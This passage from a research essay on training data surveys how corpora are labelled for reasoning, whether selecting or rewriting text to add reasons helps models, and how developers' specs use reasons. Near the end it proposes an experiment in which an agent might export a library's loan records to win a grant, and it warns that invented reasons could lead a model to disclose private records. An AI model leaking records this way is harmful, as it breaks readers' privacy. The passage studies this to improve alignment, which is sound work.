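Even a high kappa on reasoning indicators would leave some doubt about the share of documents that give reasons. Because the measure squares the distance between levels, it penalizes confusing "minimal" with "basic reasoning" only a sixteenth as much as confusing "none" with "analytical". A model could therefore score well while often getting the boundary between "minimal" and "basic reasoning" wrong, even though whether a document counts as giving reasons may depend on it.

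The reference labels may be wrong too. Idahl and colleagues point out that they trained their models on labels from large commercial models and then tested them against another large commercial model. If all the commercial models make the same mistake, agreement will look high and only human readers would notice. Such models are also more reliable as judges in some languages than in others.

### Three billion labels, and what they show so far

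The released labels cover 3,005,080,817 documents. More than half are in six European languages and come from FineWeb-2, a multilingual web corpus. Most of the English web pages come from the high-quality part of a single corpus, so a simple average over all the labels wouldn't describe the English text that most large models learn from.

In the clearest published comparison, analytical documents are about 12 times as common in the German part of FinePDFs, a collection of text extracted from PDF files, as in the German part of FineWeb-2. FinePDFs would therefore hold nearly as many analytical German documents as FineWeb-2, even though it has 36 million German documents in total and FineWeb-2 has 496 million. PDFs include many reports and papers, which may be longer than web pages and have more room for a multi-step argument. Comparing documents of similar length would show how much of the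 difference is due to length.

The amount of reasoning in a web page seems to depend less on its language than on its source. Across the six languages in FineWeb-2, reasoning levels varied less than commercial bias or information density.

### Reasoning depth in 23.6 billion web pages

The corpus that Hojel and colleagues labelled is larger but entirely in English. They started with 248 billion crawled pages and removed duplicates, pages in other languages and low-quality text, which left 23.6 billion pages with about 24 trillion tokens. Each page has labels in 12 categories, and the category closest to reason-giving is reasoning depth.

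| Level | What the page contains |
|---|---|
| No reasoning | Facts, without evidence of reasoning about them |
| Basic | Basic analysis, with minimal explanation and summarisation |
| Intermediate | Some logical steps that connect ideas and some structured thinking, but no deep examples of either |
| Advanced | Multi-step reasoning and thorough analysis, with well-developed explanations |
| Exceptional | New abstractions, theoretical frameworks, long chains of thought, original insights or proofs |

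The five levels don't match those of Idahl and colleagues. A worked solution to a school algebra problem belongs to their top level but would probably be intermediate or advanced here. A researcher therefore can't compare the share of "analytical" documents in one corpus with the share of "advanced" pages in the other.

Two further categories come from Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of educational goals. One is the kind of knowledge on the page, which can be factual, conceptual, procedural or metacognitive (about one's own learning). The other is the mental process the author demonstrates, which can be remembering, understanding, applying, analysing, evaluating or creating. Evaluating means making judgements based on criteria and standards, which comes close to giving reasons, but a reviewer can apply a standard without stating it. The researchers gave the large model only the names of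 these labels and relied on what it had already learned about Bloom's taxonomy.

They measured agreement with two reference models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 2,017 random pages. A score of 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Category | Large model | Small model trained on its labels |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning depth | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Bloom, mental process | 0.73 | 0.70 |
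| Bloom, kind of knowledge | 0.62 | 0.63 |

It is odd that the small model did so much better on reasoning depth than the model it learned from. The way of scoring may help explain this. A labeller could give each page two labels, and two labellers agreed if any of their labels matched. The score is

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $P_e$ the rate expected by chance. Between the large model and the small one, observed agreement rose from 90% to 98%, but chance agreement also rose, from 69% to 89%. In other words, if the small model and a reference model had each labelled a different random page, their labels would still have overlapped 89% of the time. Hojel and colleagues regard the improvement as broadly real. But chance agreement this high means that the labels cluster in a few levels, that many pages have two labels, or both. Such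 labels can agree very well and still distinguish poorly between ordinary web pages.

The researchers also asked six people to label 1,150 pages in four categories, including reasoning depth, and three people read each page. Averaged over the four categories, agreement between two people who read the same pages ranged from 0.38 to 0.54. Agreement between a person and a model ranged from 0.48 to 0.74, and agreement between two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, was 0.81. Every person agreed more with the models than with the other people.

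Hojel and colleagues take this as support for using models as the reference. It does suggest that the models' labels don't follow a standard of their own that people would reject. But the low agreement between people shows that the definitions are very open to interpretation, and the models may agree with each other partly because they learned from similar text. If three careful readers can't agree on whether a page contains basic reasoning, a precise figure for the share of such pages would suggest more certainty than there is.

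The labels are public, so anyone can count the pages at each level. The published work mostly uses them to select text for subjects such as mathematics and medicine.

### Registers and paragraphs

Another way to label a document is by register, or kind of text, such as narrative, instruction, opinion or persuasion. HPLT 3.0, a large multilingual web corpus, has register labels. Idahl and colleagues include similar labels for document type, such as "instructional", "procedural" and "opinion_editorial", and a document can have several.

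A text's register affects how likely it is to give reasons, but doesn't determine whether it does. "Closing the bridge was a disgrace, and the council must reopen it tomorrow" is clearly opinion but gives no reason, while a manual for the same bridge might explain why each bolt needs checking.

Labeling single paragraphs comes closer to measuring the reasons themselves. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared opinion essays by people and language models, and used a model to label every paragraph in two ways. One label is the paragraph's role in the argument: thesis, support, counterclaim, rebuttal, concession, reframing, implication, proposal or none. The other is the way it is written: argumentation, exposition, narration or description.

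In 1,039 short essays written for debates in the *New York Times*, 71.5% of paragraphs were argumentation. Even though the newspaper had commissioned the essays to take a side, more than a quarter of their paragraphs did something else, which a single label for each essay would hide. The figure doesn't generalize to the web, where most pages do not argue for anything.

Language models answering the same questions wrote more argumentation than people did, at 89.7% when the prompt called for varied essays and 89.1% when it supplied a human writer's position. But models that received only the question followed one supporting paragraph with another less often than people did, 36.0% of the time compared with 50.5%. They moved straight from a supporting paragraph to a proposal more than twice as often as people did.

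Kim and colleagues also extracted each essay's sub-arguments, which they define as the individual claims, pieces of evidence, warrants and qualifications that support the main argument. Of these schemes, this one comes closest to counting reasons. Among essays with the same main argument, 41.0% of the sub-arguments from people were unique, compared with 9.1% of those from models that received only the question. A corpus with a lot of model-written opinion could therefore score higher on argumentation while containing fewer different reasons.

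### One passage under each scheme

Consider an invented notice on the wall of a pottery studio:

> Leave the kiln shut until it reads below 60°C. Then open the vent, wait ten minutes and unload from the top shelf. Cold air cracks hot glaze. Hartley Kilns: because every pot matters.

The table shows the labels that follow most naturally from each scheme's definitions, although a trained classifier might choose differently.

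| Scheme | Label | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Counting "because" | One match | The slogan, which supports no claim |
| Idahl and colleagues, reasoning indicators | Basic reasoning | One sentence justifies the first instruction |
| Hojel and colleagues, reasoning depth | None or basic | The only explanation is five words long |
| Hojel and colleagues, Bloom | Procedural knowledge, applying | The notice sets out a method |
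| Register | Instruction | The purpose is to get the kiln unloaded safely |
| Kim and colleagues, way of writing | Exposition | The notice explains a procedure and argues no position |
| Kim and colleagues, sub-arguments | "Cold air cracks hot glaze" | It supports the instruction to keep the kiln shut |

Deleting the sentence about glaze removes the only reason in the notice. The count of words like "because", the register, the Bloom labels and the way of writing stay the same. The level of reasoning should drop, but by just one step. Only the list of sub-arguments clearly shows what was removed. The word-count rule in the rubric of Idahl and colleagues would classify the notice as explanatory with or without its reason, because one "because" in about 50 tokens is a rate of 20 per 1,000.

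### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

The share of documents that a classifier flags is rarely the true share. Suppose a classifier flags 12% of a corpus as giving reasons. Readers check a sample and find that the classifier catches 80% of the documents that do give reasons, but also flags 5% of those that don't. If $\pi$ is the true share, then

$$0.12 = 0.80\,\pi + 0.05\,(1-\pi)$$

and therefore

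$$\pi = \frac{0.12-0.05}{0.80-0.05} \approx 0.093$$

About 9.3% of the documents give reasons. In a corpus of 1,000 documents, that is 93, of which the classifier correctly flags 75. It also wrongly flags 45 of the other 907. More than a third of the 120 flagged documents therefore give no reasons, which matters to a developer who wants to train on the flagged documents and not just count them.

The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, because most documents don't give reasons and any of them could be wrongly flagged. Suppose the 5% rate came from 20 mistakes in 400 documents. Its 95% confidence interval would run from about 3.3% to 7.6%. The true share would be 11.3% at the lower end of that interval and 6.1% at the upper end. The 80% also comes from a sample, which adds uncertainty.

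False alarms can also distort comparisons between corpora. If the same classifier flags 6% of a second corpus, that corpus seems to contain half as many documents with reasons as the first. After correction, its share is 1.3%, about a seventh of the first corpus's corrected share. False alarms could therefore make the 12-fold difference between German PDFs and web pages too small, or too large if the classifier tends to mistake long, formal documents for analytical ones. Researchers would need to measure the error rates separately for each source to find out.

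Researchers would also need to measure a classifier's error rate separately for each language. Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, examined ten classifiers that score web pages for quality or topic. One widely used quality classifier, trained on English text, gave websites in other languages a median score of 0.29, compared with 0.0005 for English ones. Classifiers that detect reasoning might vary less between languages, but an error rate measured on English pages does not reliably predict the error rate on Finnish pages.

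The readers' sample should also come from many different websites. Ostendorff found that between 43% and 62% of the variation in scores lay between websites, so pages from one site resemble each other. If a sample has $m$ pages from each site and a share $\rho$ of the variation lies between sites, its variance is larger than that of an equally large sample of unrelated pages by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

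With five pages per site and $\rho = 0.5$, the factor is 3. Checking 3,000 pages from 600 sites would then be as informative as checking one page from each of 1,000 sites. This assumes that reasoning labels cluster by site as much as quality scores do, which seems likely for sites like encyclopaedias and online shops.

When the reference labels come from another model, as they do in both large projects, the correction can't remove that model's mistakes. The 80% and the 5% then describe how often the small model matches the large one, so the formula gives the share of documents that the large model would have flagged.

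### Counting documents or counting tokens

A model learns from tokens, and documents that give reasons may be longer than others. Suppose that 90 of 1,000 documents give reasons and average 2,000 tokens, while the other 910 average 600. The documents with reasons then hold

$$\frac{90 \times 2000}{90 \times 2000 + 910 \times 600} = \frac{180{,}000}{726{,}000} \approx 25\%$$

of the tokens, although they make up only 9% of the documents.

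Two collections that Hojel and colleagues selected from their corpus show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Pages in the whole corpus average about 1,000 tokens. The first collection contains scientific pages about medicine that were technically correct and showed at least basic reasoning. These average about 1,800 tokens and make up 1.0% of the corpus's pages but 1.8% of its tokens. The second contains pages about programming with at least intermediate reasoning. These average about 3,400 tokens and make up 0.18% of the pages but 0.6% of the tokens. The selection also depended on subject and type of page, so reasoning may not be what makes these pages longer.

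The 25% in the example can overstate the share of text that states reasons, because a long document can contain a few explanations among many pages of description. If a fifth of the tokens in those 90 documents belong to reasons, reasons make up 5% of the whole corpus. A researcher could therefore report 5%, 9% or 25% for the same corpus, depending on whether they count the tokens in the reasons themselves, the documents that contain reasons, or all the tokens in those documents. A developer may also repeat some sources during training, which changes the proportions again. Going through the 90 documents twice and the rest once would raise the 90 documents' share of the training tokens from 25% to 40%.

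### What the labels leave out

A label for a whole document doesn't show which of its claims come with reasons. A library's website might explain at length why it closes early on Fridays but give no reason for the rule about loan records, and a classifier could still reasonably label the page explanatory. But Li and colleagues varied whether particular rules came with reasons. To learn how often rules come with reasons in ordinary text, a researcher would have to find the passages that state a rule and check each for a reason.

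The method that Kim and colleagues used to extract sub-arguments could be a starting point. One of the researchers checked 30 essays and found that all 134 sub-arguments the model had extracted were in the text, and that it had missed no substantive ones. But those essays were short, and each defended a position. Web pages are often less orderly, and having a large model read billions of them would cost far more than running a small classifier.

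The labels also don't distinguish good reasons from bad ones, so the false argument for baking cakes at 450°F would count as explanatory. Hojel and colleagues label technical correctness separately, which could help exclude such text, but their large model agreed less with the reference models on that category than on any other, at 0.52.

Finally, these labels describe only public corpora. Hojel and colleagues note that even developers who release their models rarely disclose what their training data contained. Developers filter the public web in their own ways and add licensed books, private data and synthetic text. The share of reasons in a leading model's training data could therefore be much higher or lower than in any public corpus, and only its developer could measure it.

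## Choosing and rewriting training text

Developers label text mainly to choose what to train on. They can keep the pages with the labels they want, or have a model rewrite pages to add reasons. Nearly all the experiments on either method measure knowledge and skill, not behaviour.

### Selecting by topic, correctness and reasoning together

Hojel and colleagues tested their labels in *Essential-Web v1.0* by training models with 2.3 billion parameters. Each model first trained on 320 billion tokens of general text. It then trained on 80 billion tokens of a selected dataset while the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, fell to zero. Starting from a partly trained model makes differences on hard tests easier to see.

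For mathematics, the filter kept a page only if it met four conditions:

1. Its main subject was mathematics.
2. It was a suitable type of page, such as a tutorial or a question-and-answer thread.
3. Its label for technical correctness was one of the top two.
4. It showed at least basic reasoning.

Fewer than one page in a thousand passed. The pages that passed held 29 billion tokens, so the model trained on them nearly three times. The table compares this set with general web text, with three mathematics collections built by other teams, and with a second set that Hojel and colleagues selected differently.

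| Text for the last 80 billion tokens | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| General web text | 4.8% | 4.4% |
| MegaMath Web, top 10% | 9.8% | 7.9% |
| OpenWebMath | 14.6% | 9.3% |
| Correct mathematics that shows reasoning | 21.3% | 11.0% |
| Mathematics pages ranked by the FineMath classifier | 22.4% | 11.5% |
| FineMath 3+ | 26.4% | 11.7% |

The rise from 4.8% to 21.3% mostly shows the effect of training on a lot of mathematics rather than very little, because mathematics makes up less than 0.5% of the crawled web. It doesn't measure the value of reasoning. Correctness is also hard to separate from reasoning, because the top level of each label mentions proofs, so a page with a sound proof scores highly on both.

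The set ranked by the FineMath classifier is a more useful comparison. Hojel and colleagues selected it by topic and classifier score, without the reasoning label, and it did as well as the set selected with the label. The reasoning and correctness labels together therefore gained nothing measurable over an existing mathematics classifier. This doesn't show that reasoning is worthless, because the classifier may favour worked solutions too. A cleaner test would compare correct mathematics pages of the same type and length that differ only in how much reasoning they contain.

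In other subjects, similar filters did little on their own. Hojel and colleagues kept only programming pages that showed at least intermediate reasoning, and a model trained on them wrote code about as well as one trained on general web text. Half the text in both training runs was Python code, which may have hidden a difference. The model trained on the medical set scored 67.0% on PubMedQA, a test based on research abstracts, compared with 70.6% for the one trained on general web text, a drop that chance could explain.

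Adding a second classifier helped much more. It favours text that resembles instruction data and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. With it, the medical set's score on the medical part of MMLU, a broad knowledge test, rose from 29.5% to 39.2%. The gain might have come from explanatory text, or from a question-and-answer format like the test's. The general web text had already passed the same classifier, which could be why the first medical set did not clearly outperform it.

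### Selecting by a reasoning score alone

In *Meta-rater*, Zhuang, Peng and colleagues (2025) come closer to isolating the effect of reasoning. They used small models, trained on a large model's ratings, to score a 627-billion-token corpus for reasoning, readability, cleanliness and professional knowledge. A text scored highly for reasoning if it contained multi-step logic and thorough analysis. They then trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 30 billion tokens chosen in different ways. They kept each source's share fixed, but texts that reason more may still cover different topics within a source.

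| How the text was chosen | Average accuracy on eight tests |
|---|---|
| At random | 43.78% |
| Reasoning | 45.28% |
| Cleanliness | 45.68% |
| Readability | 45.89% |
| Educational value | 46.16% |
| 25 measures combined | 47.01% |
| At random, with twice as much text | 45.70% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 43.15% |
| Easiest for a model to predict | 41.53% |

Selecting text for reasoning helped, but less than selecting clean or readable text or doubling the amount of random text. Most of the gain was on general knowledge questions, and none of the eight tests covered mathematics. Two methods in the table made results worse. Choosing text similar to Wikipedia raised general knowledge scores by about two points but lowered scores for common sense and reading comprehension.

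Selection may matter less when every candidate already contains reasoning. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) tested selection on 62,562 fine-tuning examples with written reasoning. The researchers scored each example for the structure of its reasoning, then compared training on the best quarter with training on a random quarter. They had predicted a gain of more than 2 points, but the best quarter gave a score of 69.5 and the random quarter 69.0, a difference well within chance. Training on all the examples also gave 69.5. Well-structured reasoning can still be wrong, so the test doesn't show that the quality of the reasoning is unimportant.

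### Selecting by register

Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Register Always Matters*, selected web text by register instead. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each and averaged the results of nine tests. None of the nine main registers did as well alone as a random sample of the whole corpus. News, a subtype of narrative, was among the worst. Only text that the classifier had labelled as both instructions and information beat the random sample. Such pages might explain their instructions more often, but the researchers didn't measure that.

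They then mixed registers in equal shares. Adding opinion (reviews, opinion blogs and sermons) to a mixture of instructions and descriptions greatly improved the results. Adding either online discussion or interviews and speeches lowered them. Because the total amount of text stayed the same, each addition displaced text that had been helping, so the drop may not mean that discussion is harmful in itself.

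Opinion pieces often argue for their claims, so the result could reflect a benefit from reasons, but they also differ from manuals in subject, vocabulary and style. The benefit also depended on the test. Training on instructions alone gave some of the best scores on physical common sense and some of the worst on MMLU. A developer who selects text for one ability may therefore weaken another.

### Rewriting text to add reasons

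Rewriting can add reasons to text on any subject, while selection can only find reasons that someone has already written. Rewriting can work very well in mathematics. Wang and colleagues trained two models from scratch, one with generated analyses and one without, and then fine-tuned both on the same worked solutions. On 500 problems from MATH, the model trained with analyses scored 82.4% and the other scored 33.8%.

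Direct comparisons of rewriting with selection are rare. *Essential-Web v1.0* includes results for MegaMath Web Pro, a set of selected mathematics pages that Llama 3.3 70B had rewritten. A model trained on it scored about the same on GSM8K (27.3%) as one trained on FineMath 3+, but scored 41.4% on the mathematics questions in MMLU, compared with 32.3% for the FineMath 3+ model. The rewriting cleaned up the pages as well as changing their content, so the gain doesn't show what added reasons contribute.

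Rewriting takes far more computing per page than labelling. Hojel and colleagues labelled roughly 270 million tokens per chip-hour, while Wang and colleagues' generator covered under 2 million tokens of documents per chip-hour. Hojel's team used newer chips, which explains part of the gap. Labels can also be reused for other selections. Still, labelling can take a significant share of a small project's computing. Rating their corpus took Zhuang and colleagues 1.4 times as much computing as training a 1.3-billion-parameter model, but only 17% as much as training a 3.3-billion-parameter model.

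Using a smaller model to generate the analyses may save computation without making the trained model worse. When Wang and colleagues replaced their 7-billion-parameter generator with a 1.5-billion-parameter one, the trained model did better on six of eight tests. They suggest that the smaller model's analyses may be easier for another model to learn from.

Selection and rewriting can both reduce variety. Selection discards most of the corpus, and the single-register results show that a narrow selection can do more harm than good. Rewriting keeps the subject matter but can make the reasoning more uniform, as Kim and colleagues found when they compared the sub-arguments in essays by people and models. Wang and colleagues tried to increase variety by asking the generator to focus on a random point in each document, but the gains were slight.

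Rewriting also doesn't necessarily add missing reasons. In a sample of 20,000 documents, Wang and colleagues' generator wrote about 50% more for pages labelled as advanced reasoning than for pages labelled as having no reasoning. A developer who wants explanations for unexplained rules would probably have to ask for them specifically.

A model told to add missing reasons to a text may invent them. Suppose a library's website says that it closes early on Fridays but doesn't say why. The model might write that few people visit then, when the staff actually use the time for training. If the invented reason is repeated across thousands of documents, a model trained on them may learn it as a fact, much as Slocum and colleagues' models learned false facts from consistent documents. The format used in *Self-Improving Training &amp; Thinking* is safer in one respect, because a program could delete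 the inserted thoughts and confirm that the source is intact, but this wouldn't check whether the reasons are true.

The people who wrote a company's rules are the safest source of reasons for them. A developer could also tell the writing model not to invent motives, as Khursheed and colleagues did, and leave a rule unexplained when nobody knows the reason.

### Whether bad reasons teach as well as good ones

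If false reasons taught a model as much as true ones, checking them would matter less. Experiments with derivations disagree about this.

In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues trained models with 0.5 billion parameters to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a record of the steps a search algorithm took, and the path it found. In a corrupted version of the data, the record came from a different maze. Models trained on the corrupted records did about as well as those trained on correct ones, and better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. Models trained on correct records did much better than those trained on paths alone.

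In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), two of whom had worked on the maze study, ran a similar test on arithmetic word problems. A program generated the problems and could check every step of a solution. Models with 124 million parameters trained on problems of up to 15 operations. Some trained on correct solutions, some on solutions with part of the text scrambled, and some on solutions to other problems. The final answer in the training text was right in all three cases.

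| Solution steps in training | Problems of up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| 10% scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| 30% scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| From another problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |

The 81.7% in the last row comes mostly from short problems, which the model may have learned to solve without using the written steps. On the longest problems, it did barely better than a program that always answers zero, which would be right about 15% of the time. Matching the swapped solutions for number of operations made no difference. Models trained on slightly damaged steps did as well as those trained on correct ones, but models trained on irrelevant steps failed once the problems got long. A developer who tested only short, familiar problems could easily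 miss that failure.

The two tasks may differ in how much the model needs the steps. Ruan and colleagues' mismatched thoughts also helped with mathematics, though less than matching ones. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper, describes a question-answering experiment in which fine-tuning on incorrect steps worked better than on correct ones. In all these tests, researchers scored the final answer, and the training text gave the right answer even when the steps were wrong.

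There seems to be no comparable experiment on reasons for rules or values, and these results may not carry over to them. A wrong step in a solution does no harm if the answer is right, but a model may apply a wrong reason to new cases. If documents say that the library keeps loan records private to save paper, a model that learned this reason might read the records out over the phone, which uses no paper. The cheese experiment by Li and colleagues supports this concern, since their models generalized from whichever reason the documents gave.

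### Two developers' specs as data choices

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution give reasons different roles. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as combining background values with explicit rules. An opening section sets out OpenAI's goals and how it balances them. A "chain of command" ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Some rules are hard limits, while others are defaults that a user or developer can change. For difficult cases, the Spec lists considerations and gives short examples, most of which pair an acceptable answer with an unacceptable one. In one example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The acceptable answer provides the plan, and the unacceptable one starts by questioning the ethics of the business.

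OpenAI argues that explicit rules let the public tell a fault from an intended behaviour, give staff and evaluators a common standard, and make a model more predictable when it lacks full information about a user's situation. It says even a more intelligent model would need such rules, because intelligence alone doesn't determine which trade-offs between values are right. But it also expects that more autonomous systems will need skills and dispositions that no set of rules fully captures.

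The values in the opening section help to interpret unclear rules. OpenAI doesn't want the model to pursue the goal of benefiting humanity on its own. Training text that followed this approach could explain a rule's purpose, but would present it as the developer's purpose, not as a motive that allows the model to overrule its instructions.

Anthropic's constitution relies more on explanation and presents its values as ones Claude itself should hold. Kutasov and colleagues used it directly to produce training text in the form of documents, stories and advice.

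The published documents don't cover everything the companies train on. OpenAI says the Spec describes the behaviour it wants, not how it produces that behaviour, and is written mainly for people. The two companies' models also differ in size, data and later training, so comparing them can't show which approach to reasons works better.

### What to write for a fact, a rule, a value or a skill

The table marks advice as tested if an experiment compared it with an alternative, and as inferred if it only follows from related results.

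| Purpose | Advice | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | State it directly and consistently in varied documents | Tested by Slocum and colleagues |
| Fact | Include passages where the reader has to infer it | Tested by Zhang and colleagues on invented facts |
| Fact | Explain why it is true if it has many practical consequences | Inferred |
| Rule | Add reasons or sub-rules to a bare list | Tested by Li and colleagues, but Khursheed and colleagues found little difference with another kind of reason |
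| Rule | Use reasons for unforeseen cases and sub-rules for known hard ones | Inferred |
| Value | Explain it in documents, then demonstrate it in conversations | Tested by Li and colleagues against either stage alone |
| Value | Give only reasons that the model may safely apply elsewhere | Inferred from the cheese and loyalty experiments |
| Skill | Add worked steps to mathematical text | Tested by Ruan and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues |
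| Skill | Check that the steps belong to the problem | Tested, with conflicting results from Puduppully and colleagues and Valmeekam and colleagues |

Even the tested items have been tested only on particular models and tasks. The evidence is strongest for mathematical skill, where several teams got large gains with different methods. The test that used documents and conversations to teach values did not isolate the effect of the reasons.

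### A control to run before crediting reasons

A developer who adds reasons to training text and sees an improvement should compare the model with one trained on the same claims without the reasons. The versions of the library rule show how to write the texts for this comparison. Each version has 29 words, although a real experiment should match token counts.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| With its reason | The library's assistant does not tell one reader what another has borrowed. People borrow books about illness, debt and divorce, and they stop if a neighbour can find out. |
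| With neutral text | The library's assistant does not tell one reader what another has borrowed. People borrow books about illness, debt and divorce, and the library shelves them near the front door. |
| With another rule's reason | The library's assistant does not tell one reader what another has borrowed. Crumbs attract the beetles that eat bindings, and a single infested shelf can cost thousands to treat. |

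The neutral version keeps most of the vocabulary but removes the explanation. The last version gives a reason that belongs to a rule against eating in the reading room. If each reason appears equally often in the first and last versions of the whole dataset, those versions differ only in which rule each reason accompanies.

The experiment would then run as follows:

1. Generate the same number of documents for each version, with equal token counts, equal variety and the same number of statements of each rule.
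2. Train copies of one model on each version, then on identical demonstrations. These must not state the reasons, either in the answers or in a chain of thought, or every copy will learn them.
3. Test the copies on tasks that differ in kind from the demonstrations, such as an agent that could win the library a grant by exporting its loan records. Score what the model does, not whether it mentions privacy.
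4. Give every copy the same later training, including any RL, and repeat the tests.

To leave room for improvement, models trained on at least one version of the text should still misbehave fairly often. The test also needs several training runs per version. If the misbehaviour rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, about five runs per version give an 80% chance of detecting a true 10-point difference. Detecting a 5-point difference with the same chance takes about 17 runs per version.

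To see how much of the benefit lasts, the developer can compare the gap between two versions before and after the later training:

$$R = \frac{h_{\text{neutral, after}} - h_{\text{reason, after}}}{h_{\text{neutral, before}} - h_{\text{reason, before}}}$$

Here $h$ is the rate of harmful actions. Suppose later training lowers the rate from 10% to 8% in the model that learned the reasons, and from 30% to 12% in the model that learned the neutral text. The first model has improved, but the gap between the two has shrunk from 20 points to 4, so $R = 0.2$. The later training would have taught most of what the reasons had added, even without them.
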